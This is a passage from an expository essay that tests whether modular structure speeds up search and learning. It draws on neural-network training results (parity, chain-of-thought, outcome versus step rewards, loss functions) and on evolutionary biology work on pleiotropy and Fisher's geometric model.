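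| 50% | 0.063 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.130 | 0.0016 |
| 75% | 0.316 | 0.063 |
| 90% | 0.656 | 0.410 |
| 99% | 0.961 | 0.922 |

For parity, the multiplier can also be negative. If module five is right 40% of the time and the remaining modules are perfect, the multiplier for module three is −0.2, and gradient descent makes module three worse even if it is already right 90% of the time. The objection is literally true here, but two inverted modules give the correct parity, so gradient descent is still moving towards a solution. Some of the coin-reading networks described earlier probably swapped heads and tails in this way.

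*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) studies models that choose a chain of operations and receive a reward only for a correct final answer. It states that learning succeeds if choosing the right operation at each step raises the chance of overall success by at least a fixed margin. A conjunction of parts that all work some of the time meets this condition, though the margin may be tiny, but parity does not meet it when the modules are guessing.

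### Rewards for long chains of steps

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes outcome supervision, where the learner finds out only whether the result was right, from process supervision, where it gets a label for every step. It also defines a partial form, with a label after every *k* steps.

*TIER* (2026) shows how badly outcome supervision can do on a conjunction. Its task is to answer requests by combining software tools, where a wrong step usually spoils the result. A model rewarded only for the outcome solved 94.38% of one-step problems, 1.25% of two-step problems and none with more than four steps. If each step had kept its 94% success rate, about 89% of the two-step answers would have been right, so the model had failed to learn how to combine steps. With a more detailed reward for the execution of each step, a model solved 90% of six-step problems in a separate validation set.

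Rewarding intermediate steps can also do harm. One method in *TIER* rewarded similarity to a reference sequence of tool calls. It gave low rewards to correct solutions that took a different route, and training moved the model away from them.

The benefit should grow with the number of parts, since the multiplier shrinks with each added part. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) fits this prediction. It added rewards for verifiable subtasks to a system that invents its own training problems. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving several apps, the extra rewards gave little consistent benefit on simple tasks but substantially raised success on the most complex ones.

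### Training with and without labels for the parts

Older experiments isolate the problem more cleanly because they train the same divided network both ways. *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) used images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing three small shapes that could be rotated or enlarged. The only label for each image was whether all three shapes were of the same kind. One small network was applied to each of 64 blocks of the image. It had 11 outputs, enough to identify one of ten shapes or an empty block. A second network combined these outputs into an answer.

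The two networks were trained one after the other when each block had labels, and together on the final answer when it didn't. Both cases used the same division into parts, so the difference in error comes from the labels. The table shows error rates on new images, where guessing gives 50%.

| Training images | With labels for the blocks | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
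| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Standard methods without this structure mostly stayed near 50%. A larger network with the same structure reached 6.7% from final answers alone, after extensive tuning. The network in the right-hand column of the table made no errors on its training images at any of the three sizes, so the search had enough signal to fit the data, but the settings it found usually didn't carry over to new images.

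Generic networks can learn a composed task without such hints, although Gülçehre and Bengio had suggested they might need them. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, trained an ordinary five-layer network on the final answer alone, with no built-in division into blocks, and it reached 1% error on the set of 80,000 images. It had 98.5% fewer parameters than Gülçehre and Bengio's larger network, but it used newer methods for initialising the weights, normalising activity and adjusting step sizes. Even a reproduction of the earlier network made progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data. Much of the earlier difficulty in learning from an aggregate score therefore came from the training methods of the time.

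Ramapuram and Webb then devised a harder task, in which a network must detect whether all the symbols in an image can be paired off by type. With eight symbols of four types, no conventional network exceeded 92% accuracy after 100 million examples. A network they designed around counting visual features solved the task when trained only on the final answers. A suitable architecture can therefore sometimes make labels for the parts unnecessary.

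Parity has proved harder to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a system on sets of *k* small images, each with one line sloping up or down. The label was the parity of the *k* slopes. One network processed every image and another combined its outputs. With labels for the individual slopes, the system learned within 2,500 training steps for every *k* they tested. With the final label alone, it learned for *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, but for *k* = 3 its accuracy was still at chance after 20,000 steps.

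Three images may already be too many because a small early improvement in the reader barely changes the whole system's score. If the reader gets 51% of slopes right and the second network combines them perfectly, the system is right 51% of the time for one image, 50.02% for two and 50.0004% for three. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved, for an idealised version of the task, that the part of the gradient that depends on what the reader should learn shrinks exponentially with the number of images, *k*. Gülçehre and Bengio had blamed effective local minima, where training stalls although better solutions exist, but the later analysis points instead to gradients with too little information and too much noise.

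A related theorem in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* is more general. The task is to find the parity of an unknown subset of *d* bits, which could be any of 2ᵈ subsets. The parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, and no fixed function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets at once. A network's derivatives are such fixed functions, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is correct. It varies between subsets by at most order 1/2ᵈ, about one part in a billion for 30 bits, and in the experiments training stalled at around 30 bits. The result holds for every architecture, so building the right number of modules into the network doesn't help if the search has only the aggregate score.

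Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, gave networks labels for the steps of this same task. Half of the *d* bits count, and the labels give the parities of pairs of these bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the final answer. With these labels, Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time, learns the task in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with *d*. Without them, full gradient descent needs exponentially many. (The negative result doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses random samples of the data and can learn parities from specially constructed starting weights.)

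They also trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, at the size of the language model BERT-base. With 32 bits, it learned easily when given the labelled steps, but without them it learned nothing in over two million training iterations.

Like Simon's clicks, the labels let the search find one part of the solution at a time. Without them, it has to find the right 16 bits out of 32 among 601,080,390 possible choices. The first label, the parity of one pair, leaves only 496 pairs to consider. The person who supplies the labels has therefore done most of the search. Wies and colleagues left open whether a small fixed number of labels would give a similar advantage.

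Serial chains without parity can also be hard to train. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) stacked copies of a module that only had to pass a number through a narrow layer unchanged. One module was easy to train, but each additional one multiplied the training effort by about ten. But the modules used sigmoid units, which weaken gradients as they pass back through many layers, so the factor of ten is probably weak evidence about current networks.

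### Chains of thought

Newer work usually supplies intermediate steps as a chain of thought, where the model writes out its working before the answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained small transformers on the parity of strings of 8 to 256 bits. Models trained on written steps were 100% accurate at every length. Models trained only on the final answer were 66% accurate at 8 bits and no better than chance on longer strings. Padding the answer with filler symbols didn't help.

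Written steps might help by guiding training or by giving the model somewhere to store its results. A third group of models had only the guidance. They received targets for the running results during training but answered without writing any steps. In this group, 15 of 18 training runs solved the task, so a network of this kind can compute parity without written steps. However, the aggregate score does not provide a way to find the right weights.

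*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer learning the parity of an unknown subset of bits. The model first learns with written steps, which training gradually removes until the model gives the parity immediately. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a much better learning guarantee for parity with a chain of thought than without one, though a weak guarantee alone doesn't prove that learning will fail.

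It helps if the computation is divided into the same steps in every example. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on the parity of *k* out of 100 bits. The number of examples needed hardly depended on *k* when every example combined the bits in the same order, but grew roughly in proportion to *k* when the order varied at random. Even that is far fewer examples than training without steps requires.

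Multiplication is a less artificial case. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined why standard training fails on products of two four-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer depends on many products of individual digits, but a running sum summarises them. With a second loss for predicting that running sum, a two-layer transformer reached 99% accuracy without a chain of thought.

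Leaving one difficult step undivided can still make the final answer wrong. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), small models wrote out the partial products of a multiplication, then had to add as many as nine numbers in a single step. They got none of the multi-digit products right. For 983 × 43, one model listed all six partial products correctly but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269.

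### When a part is useful by itself

One member of the 2022 project replied to the objection by suggesting that a score may reward parts of the computation as well as the whole. The digit adder, for example, could earn a reward for recognising individual digits. That would work, but it is process supervision, in which a designer makes the fourth premise true by adding the reward by hand. The member's more interesting example is the eye. On this account, the first eyes only detected areas of bright light, which would have helped an animal find its way in water and hide from predators long before eyes could form images.

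The score in this example is still an aggregate, the animal's success in reproducing. But it rises when one part works and the others don't yet exist. Whether it does so can depend on details of the scoring, even for a task as simple as digit addition. If all pairs of digits are equally likely, the best possible results are:

| Score | Reads neither digit | Reads the left digit | Reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
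| Average squared error of the sum | 16.5 | 8.25 | 0 |
| Sums exactly right | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Log loss (natural logarithm) | 2.79 | 2.30 | 0 |

Someone who reads neither digit does best by always guessing 9, which is right for ten of the 100 pairs. Reading the left digit perfectly still leaves ten equally likely sums, so the success rate stays at 10%. A search that counts correct sums would therefore find no advantage in a perfect left reader by itself. Reading the left digit does, however, halve the squared error. It also lowers log loss, which penalises a network according to the probability it gave to the true answer. Networks usually train on these two kinds of loss, which is one reason DeepProbLog could learn to read digits from their sums.

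A part doesn't have to be useful alone to evolve, as long as it is useful once the earlier parts are in place. Suppose the score is s₁ + s₁s₂, where s₁ is the quality of light detection and s₂ is the quality of a lens. Improving s₁ raises the score even when s₂ is zero. Improving s₂ raises it only in proportion to s₁, so the lens can start to evolve once light detection exists. If the score were s₁s₂ and both parts were near zero, improving either one alone would barely raise the score.

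A search may need a reward for the parts only for a while. Gülçehre and Bengio trained their network with labels for the blocks during a single pass through 40,000 images, after which it had 39% error on new ones. After 18 more passes without these labels, it made no errors. Similarly, an ability that was once useful by itself could give evolution a starting point, even if that benefit later disappeared.

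The same approach works for parity if the training tasks arrive in the right order. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model to predict the parity of the first few bits, then of one more, and so on. The model keeps each result as an internal token, which is a list of numbers, so at the next stage it only has to combine that result with one new bit. Nobody labels these tokens, but training with them gives much better results than the same sequence of tasks without them. People arranged that sequence, whereas in evolution the environment has to reward the simpler abilities, and the later system has to be able to build on them.

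Training on different questions can also supply the missing information. *Neural Module Networks* (2015) answers questions about images by assembling a network from reusable modules, such as one for finding cats and one for combining two findings with "and". The modules' starting weights have nothing to do with these names, and the only training signal is the final answer, yet the modules came to do the jobs their names suggest. The cat module appears in many questions alongside different partners, so weights that work only by cancelling one partner's errors will fail with the others. But the designers fixed which modules each question uses, so this result supports the claim about speed within a single search and is not evidence about emergence.

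## Mutations that affect several traits at once

The third premise of the hypothesis is that a search can change one part without disturbing the others. Otherwise, knowing which part is at fault doesn't help much. In biology the obstacle is pleiotropy, where one gene or mutation affects several traits. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives the example of the mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, which mainly damage the lungs but also make men infertile. A mutation that improves one trait will often push others away from values that were already good, and whether it spreads depends on whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

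In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) argued that organisms can improve step by step only if progress in one part doesn't, on average, undo past progress elsewhere. Most mutations should therefore affect only part of the organism. They call the relation between genes and traits modular if each gene's effects fall mainly on traits that serve the same function. Their best example is the fruit fly gene *eyeless*. When experimenters switched it on in the wrong tissues, eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae, complete with cornea, pigment and light receptors. A change in this one gene can move a whole eye while keeping its parts in working order.

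Attempts to evolve computer programs may illustrate the same problem. In 1959 Friedberg mutated program code at random, but the mutations scrambled the programs' behaviour so thoroughly that nothing improved. Koza succeeded in 1992 by exchanging whole branches of programs written as trees. The two systems differed in more than how much of a program's behaviour each change affected, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

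### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930, the geneticist R. A. Fisher described the problem geometrically. An organism with *n* traits is a point in *n*-dimensional space, at a distance *z* from the point that represents the best possible organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, so it nearly always changes every trait at least slightly. Biologists call this universal pleiotropy.

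If θ is the angle between the mutation and the direction of the optimum, the squared distance after the mutation is

z² − 2zr cos θ + r².

This is smaller than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so cos θ is usually close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√n. Its distribution is roughly a bell curve, and simulations in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) show that the match is already very good with ten traits. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

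1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

Suppose r/2z is 0.1, so the mutation's size is a fifth of the distance to the optimum. It helps 45% of the time with three traits, 38% with ten, 16% with 100 and 0.08% with 1,000. Extremely small mutations help almost half the time however many traits there are.

### The cost of complexity

Fisher's formula gives the probability that a mutation helps, but not how fast a population adapts. A helpful mutation starts in a single individual and usually disappears by chance. If it raises fitness by a small fraction *s*, the probability that it spreads through the population is only about 2*s*. Larger improvements therefore contribute to adaptation in two ways, because they raise fitness more and are more likely to spread.

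Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, combined this with Fisher's model. With x = r√n/2z, the distance to the optimum shrinks per mutation by about

2z (r²/n) M(x),

where M(x) is the average of (y − x)² for a standard normal *y*, counting only values of *y* above *x*. The typical step towards the optimum is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the probability that it spreads, which gives the factor 1/n. M(x) also falls as *n* rises, because fewer mutations help. So Orr concluded that the rate of adaptation declines at least as fast as 1/n. He called this the cost of complexity, and it is considerably larger than Fisher's analysis suggested. In the example above, going from ten traits to 100 cuts the chance of a helpful mutation by a little more than half, but adaptation becomes about 40 times slower.

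The slowdown also depends on the size of the mutations. Adaptation is fastest at an intermediate size, because tiny mutations seldom spread and large ones seldom help. This best size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of traits. If mutations always had the best size, Orr's formula would give a slowdown proportional to n², which is serious but grows far more slowly than the exponential time a blind search needs.

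### When a smaller reach helps

In Fisher's formula, confining a mutation to ten traits reduces *n* from 100 to 10, but it also changes *z*, since only the distance within the module now counts. The smaller *n* alone therefore doesn't show that modularity must help.

Suppose an organism has 100 traits in ten modules of ten, with r/2z again 0.1 for the whole organism. If every trait is equally far from its optimum, the distance within each module is z/√10. The smaller *n* and the smaller *z* then cancel exactly in the formula, and a mutation within one module still helps 16% of the time. If only one module is maladapted, its distance is still *z*, and a mutation there helps 38% of the time.

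In general, a module with *m* of the *n* traits and a fraction *f* of the squared distance has

x = r√m / (2z√f),

so confining a mutation to it raises the chance of improvement only if *f* is greater than m/n. In other words, the module must be more out of place than its share of the traits would suggest.

The 38% applies only to mutations that land in the right module. If mutations are equally likely to land in any of the ten, nine out of ten fall in modules that are already perfect and can only do harm. Orr's formula makes it possible to compare the overall speeds:

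| Reach of each mutation | What is out of place | Mutations that help | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 traits | Anything | 16% | 1 |
| One module of 10 | All traits equally | 16% | about 1 |
| One module of 10 | One module | 3.8% | about 4 |
| One trait | All traits equally | 0% | 0 |
| One trait | One trait | 0.5% | about 7 |

When one module is out of place, far fewer mutations help the modular organism, yet it adapts about four times as fast. Each helpful mutation takes it about four times as far on average, because the mutation doesn't move traits that were already right. In the fourth row, every trait is a tenth of *z* from its optimum. Each mutation in the most modular organism moves one trait by a fifth of *z*, so the trait either overshoots or moves the wrong way. That organism cannot adapt at all with mutations of this size, though smaller ones would work.

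In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) changed Orr's model in several ways to see whether the cost would disappear. They concluded that modularity and the other changes reduce the cost only to a limited extent. Modularity helps when only some traits are maladapted, and a higher degree of it is best when only one is. Under some conditions it slows adaptation. They found that a cost of at least 1/n always remains, and the example shows why. When a mutation is confined to a tenth of the traits, more of its movement is useful, but it affects the right traits only a tenth of the time. For very small mutations these two effects cancel, so the modular organism has no advantage.

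They also pointed out a possible benefit of having more traits. A population stuck at a local optimum, where every small change reduces fitness, may be able to improve along a dimension that a simpler organism doesn't have. Fisher's model doesn't include this possibility because it has only one optimum.

Modules don't have to be completely separate to give the advantage in the table. Suppose a mutation in the misplaced module also moves each of the other 90 traits a tenth as far as it typically moves the module's own ten. The harm depends on the square of each movement, so the chance of improvement falls only from 37.6% to 36.5%. Simon's near decomposability is therefore enough, unless the side effects are much larger or much more numerous.

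The boundaries of the modules matter more. If ten traits are away from their optima but each belongs to a different module, every module accounts for a tenth of the squared distance to the optimum, and the organism adapts no faster than one with universal pleiotropy. In an essay on modularity, Altenberg argued more generally that the advantages people credit to modularity come from alignment between the variation that mutations produce and the direction in which selection favours change. Modularity may make this alignment easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it.

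One part must therefore be far from its optimum while the rest are near theirs. Wagner and Altenberg thought this was common in nature, where a new environment may require changes to one or a few functions while selection keeps the rest unchanged. Simulations with changing goals are designed to create the same situation.

### Hansen's objection

If different traits vary independently, selection can improve each without interfering with the others. Hansen (2003), in *Is modularity necessary for evolvability?*, accepted this argument but pointed out a drawback. If each gene affects fewer traits (lower pleiotropy), fewer genes affect each trait, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. Below a certain level of pleiotropy, the added independence no longer makes up for the lost variation.

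Suppose, for example, that 100 genes influence two traits, and each gene moves any trait it affects by one unit. In a modular design, 50 genes affect only the first trait and 50 only the second, so the variance of each trait is proportional to 50. In a pleiotropic design, all 100 genes affect both traits, half of them moving the two in the same direction and half in opposite directions. The variance of each trait is then proportional to 100, and the correlations between the traits cancel. Selection can therefore change the first trait twice as fast as in the modular design without shifting the average of the second.

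This works only if many gene variants coexist in the population, so that their side effects can cancel. In Orr's model each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises, so nothing compensates for the harm it does. The pleiotropic design also has an advantage only if a gene that affects two traits moves each as far as a specialised gene would. If its total effect were the same as a specialised gene's, it would move each trait only 1/√2 as far, and both designs would have the same variance.

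*Genotype-Phenotype Maps Maximizing Evolvability* (Pavlicev and Hansen, 2011) also weighs the constraints that modularity removes against the variation it may reduce. Which effect is larger depends on how many traits real genes affect, and by how much.

### How many traits real mutations affect

For a long time theorists assumed universal pleiotropy because they had little data. Wang, Liao and Zhang published one of the first broad comparisons in 2010, using yeast, nematode worms and mice in which experimenters had disabled or suppressed individual genes. Zhang compares their results with studies that start from natural differences between individuals and look for the responsible stretches of DNA:

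| Organism and type of trait | Traits examined | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast, cell shape | 279 | 7 |
| Yeast, growth in different environments | 22 | 2 |
| Nematode, early embryo | 44 | 4 |
| Mouse, disabled genes | 308 | 6 |
| Mouse, skeleton | 70 | 6 |
| Stickleback, body shape | 54 | 1 |
| *Arabidopsis* plant, ecological traits | 144 | 1 |
| Human, genes with at least one known effect | 558 | 5 |

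The median number of traits affected per gene is always below 10% of the traits examined. Most genes affect only a few traits, but a small number affect many, including two human genes that affect 123 each. In Wang and colleagues' data, groups of genes also affected the same groups of traits far more often than they would if the links between genes and traits were shuffled at random.

These counts are probably too low, since experiments miss small effects that still matter to evolution. Zhang gives the example of a population of a million in which a 1% change in a trait alters fitness by 0.1%. Selection can then act on a change of 0.001%, which almost no measurement could detect. But nobody could disprove universal pleiotropy, because its defenders can always say that the missing effects were too small to see. In Fisher's model, undetected side effects matter little unless their squares make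 up a sizeable share of the total. The clustering is harder to interpret, because researchers often measure many traits of the same organ, and related traits tend to respond together.

Orr's calculation also assumes that a mutation's total effect stays the same however many traits it affects. If the total instead grows with the square root of that number, each trait changes by the same amount however many traits are affected, and the factor 1/n in Orr's formula disappears. The measured growth is faster, with an exponent of about 0.60 for yeast cell shape and 0.72 for *Arabidopsis*, compared with 0.5 for a square root. With any exponent above 0.5, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of pleiotropy. In the *Arabidopsis* study, signs of recent selection were strongest for gene variants with intermediate pleiotropy.

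This supports Hansen's conclusion, but the exponents may be partly an artefact. A mutation with large effects will pass the detection threshold on more traits, so it will seem to affect more traits even if every mutation affects every trait. Zhang considers it unclear whether real organisms have more or less pleiotropy than would be best for adaptation.

Pleiotropy doesn't always prevent a gene from contributing to adaptation. *Pleiotropy increases parallel selection signatures during adaptation from standing genetic variation* examined 1,775 genes whose activity had probably adapted to a new environment. More pleiotropic genes tended to change more consistently across populations, although the correlations were weak (0.26 for one measure of pleiotropy and 0.11 for the other). This result concerns the consistency of adaptation rather than its speed, so it doesn't directly contradict Orr.

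### Whether evolution reduces pleiotropy

Evolution can remove harmful pleiotropy when there is an immediate benefit. A yeast gene may be useful in one environment and harmful in another, and more than 80% of such genes tested showed signs of having evolved lower activity where they do harm. Gene duplication can have a similar effect. An ancestor of one leaf-eating monkey acquired a second copy of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down two forms of RNA. One copy kept its activity against double-stranded RNA, which probably helps to fight viruses, while the other became better at digesting single-stranded RNA in the acidic gut. The digestive copy acquired nine changes to its protein, all of which reduced its activity against double-stranded RNA. As Zhang explains, evolution could not have made these changes while a single copy had to perform both functions.

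A mutation that only limits how many traits future mutations affect doesn't benefit the individual that carries it, so selection for it is very weak. Wagner and Altenberg describe a simulation with 100 genes in which selection pushed one trait in a constant direction and held another in place. The genes' influence gradually shifted towards the first trait over about 4,000 generations, much more slowly than the trait itself changed. Sexual reproduction further weakens selection for a gene that makes good mutations more likely, because recombination separates the gene from the good mutations it helped to produce.

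Martin and Tate (2024), in *Pleiotropy increases with gene age in six model multicellular eukaryotes*, found that older genes are more pleiotropic in species ranging from humans to *Arabidopsis*, so pleiotropy does not seem to decline steadily with time. Old genes evidently gain new uses faster than duplication divides their existing ones.

### Whether modular skulls evolve faster

If modularity speeds up adaptation, animals with more modular bodies should tend to evolve faster. Biologists have tested this mostly on skulls, which are plentiful in museum collections and as fossils. They call a skull, or a region of one, integrated if its parts tend to vary together.

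*The macroevolutionary consequences of phenotypic integration* compared six regions of the skull in carnivorans, the group that includes cats, dogs and bears. Of the two most tightly integrated regions, the front of the snout evolved most slowly of the six, but the base of the skull evolved second fastest. This comparison tests the modular hypothesis only indirectly, since a region can be tightly integrated internally and still vary independently of its neighbours.

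The results also differ between groups of animals. Evans, Waltz and colleagues (2017), in *Fluctuations in Evolutionary Integration Allow for Big Brains and Disparate Faces*, studied the face and braincase in carnivorans and in a group of electric fishes. In both groups, the two regions were integrated to different degrees. They evolved at similar rates in the fishes, but in carnivorans the braincase evolved twice as fast as the face.

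*Evolutionary Patterns of Modularity in the Linkage Systems of the Skull* compared groups of wrasse and parrotfish species, which feed with linked bones that work like levers. The parrotfishes' skulls seem to divide into more modules than those of other groups, but one group of wrasses, the cheilines, had the highest rate of evolution for every shape in the study.

Darwin's finches have been a favourite example of modularity because the depth and length of their beaks can evolve separately. But *Ecological and morphological determinants of evolutionary diversification in Darwin's finches* also discusses a proposal by Navalón and colleagues that more integrated skulls may have helped Darwin's finches and Hawaiian honeycreepers to diversify rapidly after they reached their islands. The skulls of both groups are more integrated than those of related birds. The honeycreepers evolved exceptionally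 diverse skulls, according to *Cranial shape evolution in adaptive radiations of birds*.

Altenberg's point about alignment explains how integration could have this effect. If a new diet needs a coordinated change in the beak and the rest of the skull, a single mutation that changes them together may do what would take several mutations in a modular bird. The two proposals are compatible, since a beak can have separately adjustable dimensions and still vary with the rest of the skull. But both groups of birds also found new ways to live on their islands, and that opportunity may explain more of their diversity than the integration of their skulls does.

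## Speed and data under gradient descent

Mutations occur without information about which changes will help, whereas gradient descent computes a separate derivative for every parameter in one pass. The 2022 hypothesis therefore needs a different argument for its second premise, that searching many parameters together is very inefficient, when a network learns by gradient descent. Separately, the hypothesis predicted that modular networks would need less training data.

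### The shape of the loss

The simplest case is a smooth convex loss, which has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. Its Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the curvature in some direction is λ and the step size is η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − ηλ. The error grows if η is greater than 2/λ, so the most sharply curved direction limits the step size. The flattest direction then determines how long training takes.

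The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, κ. If η is 1 divided by the largest curvature, the error in the flattest direction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step, so reducing it a thousandfold takes about 6.9κ steps. When κ is 100, that means 688 steps, regardless of how many parameters the network has. The computation per step grows in proportion to the network's size.

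A search that uses only scores, unlike gradient descent, slows down as the number of parameters grows. If the bowl is perfectly round, κ is 1 and gradient descent reaches the bottom in one step. A search without derivatives might pick a random direction, move to the best point along it and repeat. With *N* parameters, each move removes on average 1/N of the squared distance to the bottom. For the 44,000 parameters of the digit network, getting a thousand times closer takes about 608,000 moves.

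Even this amount of computation grows only in proportion to *N*, rather than exponentially. If the bowl consists of *n* equal parts with separate scores, and testing a part takes 1/*n* as much computation as testing the whole, searching each part separately reduces the total computation by a factor of *n*. This saving is useful but much smaller than the one in Simon's safe.

### What splitting can improve

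Suppose a loss is the sum of two parts, A and B, each with its own parameters. Every second derivative involving one parameter from A and one from B is then zero, so the Hessian is block-diagonal. Each part's gradient is the same as if it trained alone, and the two parts share only a step size. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce every error a thousandfold.

| Curvatures in A | Curvatures in B | Steps together | Steps separately |
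|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 66 | 66 for each |
| 1 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | 6,905 | 66 for each |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 6,905 | 6,905 for A, 66 for B |

In the first row, splitting saves no computation, because 66 steps on two half-sized networks take as much as 66 steps on the whole. In the second, both parts are easy to train but no single step size suits both, and splitting makes training about a hundred times faster. Training them together with a different step size for each would be just as fast, and common optimisers such as Adam already adjust the step size for every parameter. In the last row, part A is difficult by itself, and separating it from B doesn't make it easier.

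A monolithic network also has nonzero entries outside the blocks, and these can slow training by raising the condition number. If two parameters each have curvature 1 and their cross-derivative is *c*, the condition number is (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 1.2 when *c* is 0.1, 19 when *c* is 0.9 and 199 when *c* is 0.99. A weak interaction therefore barely slows training, so near decomposability would be enough here too.

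Many weak interactions can add up, however. If every pair of *N* parameters has a cross-derivative of 0.01, the condition number is

κ = (1 + 0.01(N − 1)) / 0.99,

which is 1.1 for ten parameters and 445 for 44,000. Removing the interactions between ten equal groups would reduce the 445 to about 45.

One member of the 2022 project guessed that fine-tuning all the interactions becomes harder as a network grows. For gradient descent, this amounts to guessing that the condition number rises with size. It does in this example, but it wouldn't if the cross-derivatives shrank in proportion to 1/N. The example is also rather artificial, since the only steep direction is the one in which all the parameters rise together. Whether conditioning gets worse with size depends on the network and the task, and can't be inferred from the number of possible interactions alone.

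### More than one valley

The losses of real neural networks are not convex. Gradient descent can still reach a point where the loss is nearly flat, and the number of steps this takes doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, but that point may be a poor solution. In the worst case, the number of steps needed to find the lowest point of a smooth non-convex loss grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even with exact derivatives.

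If some training runs end in bad valleys, training the parts separately could again save a lot of computation, as it does in blind search. Suppose a network has eight independent parts, and each ends up in a good valley in half of all training runs. Getting every part into a good valley then takes an average of 256 runs of the full network or 16 runs of single parts, the same as in blind search. The 16 single-part runs take only as much computation as two full runs.

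Training the parts separately saves little if they rarely fail to train. Large networks seem to get stuck less often than small ones, which may be why people can train them whole. Parity is different because the gradient carries almost no information about the solution, and repeating the run doesn't help much.

### Recognising what and where

Researchers were studying interference in neural networks long before 2022. In 1989, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn asked why the brain uses separate visual pathways to identify objects and to locate them. Their network received a 5 by 5 grid containing one of nine small patterns in one of nine positions, which makes 81 possible images. It had nine outputs for the pattern's identity and nine for its position.

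The network had 18 hidden units between its inputs and outputs. In the monolithic version, every hidden unit connected to all 18 outputs. The best modular version reserved 14 hidden units for the "what" task and four for the easier "where" task. It learned better, even though its hidden layer had half as many connections to the outputs. A shared hidden unit can receive contradictory corrections, because one task may need a weight to rise while the other needs it to fall.

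*Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi, 2000) tested whether evolution would find this division by itself. A gene for each hidden unit determined whether it served "what", "where" or both. In the first experiment, the connection weights evolved too, and the total squared error was still about 40 after 10,000 generations of 100 networks each. In the second, only the architecture evolved, and each network learned its weights by backpropagation. The average error fell to 1.6, and the average network had 12.2 units for "what", 4.7 for "where" and 1.1 for both.

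The first experiment failed even though most of its networks were nearly modular, with only about two shared units on average. Di Ferdinando and colleagues give several reasons. A change in architecture could ruin weights that had evolved for the old one. Early selection also favoured networks that did well on the easy "where" task, so the units used for it were no longer available when "what" began to matter. And a good mutation in one module often came with a bad one in the other. They had little success even when they fixed a suitable modular architecture and evolved only the weights. A good modular architecture was therefore not enough for a search guided only by the total error, although the second experiment also used more computation per network.

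### A better loss function removes the advantage

The second experiment suggests that modularity can emerge because it makes learning easier, but Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, found that the result depends on the loss function. With squared error, which the 1989 study had used, modular networks evolved. With cross-entropy (log loss), completely non-modular networks evolved, and they learned faster than the modular ones.

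The squared-error result was also fragile. When Bullinaria doubled the number of hidden units to 36, some runs produced modular networks, others didn't, and many ended with a mixture. In *To Modularize or Not To Modularize?*, Bullinaria also let the range of starting weights evolve, and squared error again produced modular networks with 36 hidden units. The fastest modular designs needed about 38 passes through the data, while the non-modular designs trained with cross-entropy needed about 20.

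A later paper explains the difference. Suppose an output unit gives a value *o* between 0 and 1 when the correct value is *t*. With the usual S-shaped activation function, the correction that passes back through the unit is proportional to

- (t − o) × o(1 − o) for squared error,
- t − o for cross-entropy.

If the correct value is 1 and the unit gives 0.01, the squared-error correction is about 0.0098 and the cross-entropy correction is 0.99, about a hundred times larger. In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria points out that interference between tasks can push outputs to the wrong extreme. A network trained on squared error then recovers very slowly, so it benefits from modules that prevent the interference. With cross-entropy it recovers quickly and can make good use of the extra connections in a non-modular network.

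Further simulations support this explanation. Adding 0.1 to the factor o(1 − o), so that it never gets close to zero, was enough to make non-modular networks evolve with squared error. When Bullinaria let the networks evolve a mixture of the two loss functions, they moved almost entirely to cross-entropy and became non-modular. This happened regardless of network size, from nine hidden units to 1,000. Bullinaria also reports that Hüsken, Igel and Toussaint found in 2002 that pressure for fast learning favoured modularity with squared error, but could not reproduce this with cross-entropy.

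So the early experiments showed that separate modules help when the learning method handles interference badly, not that two tasks are generally easier to learn in separate modules. The third of the five premises can fail in a monolithic network without making the network learn more slowly overall.

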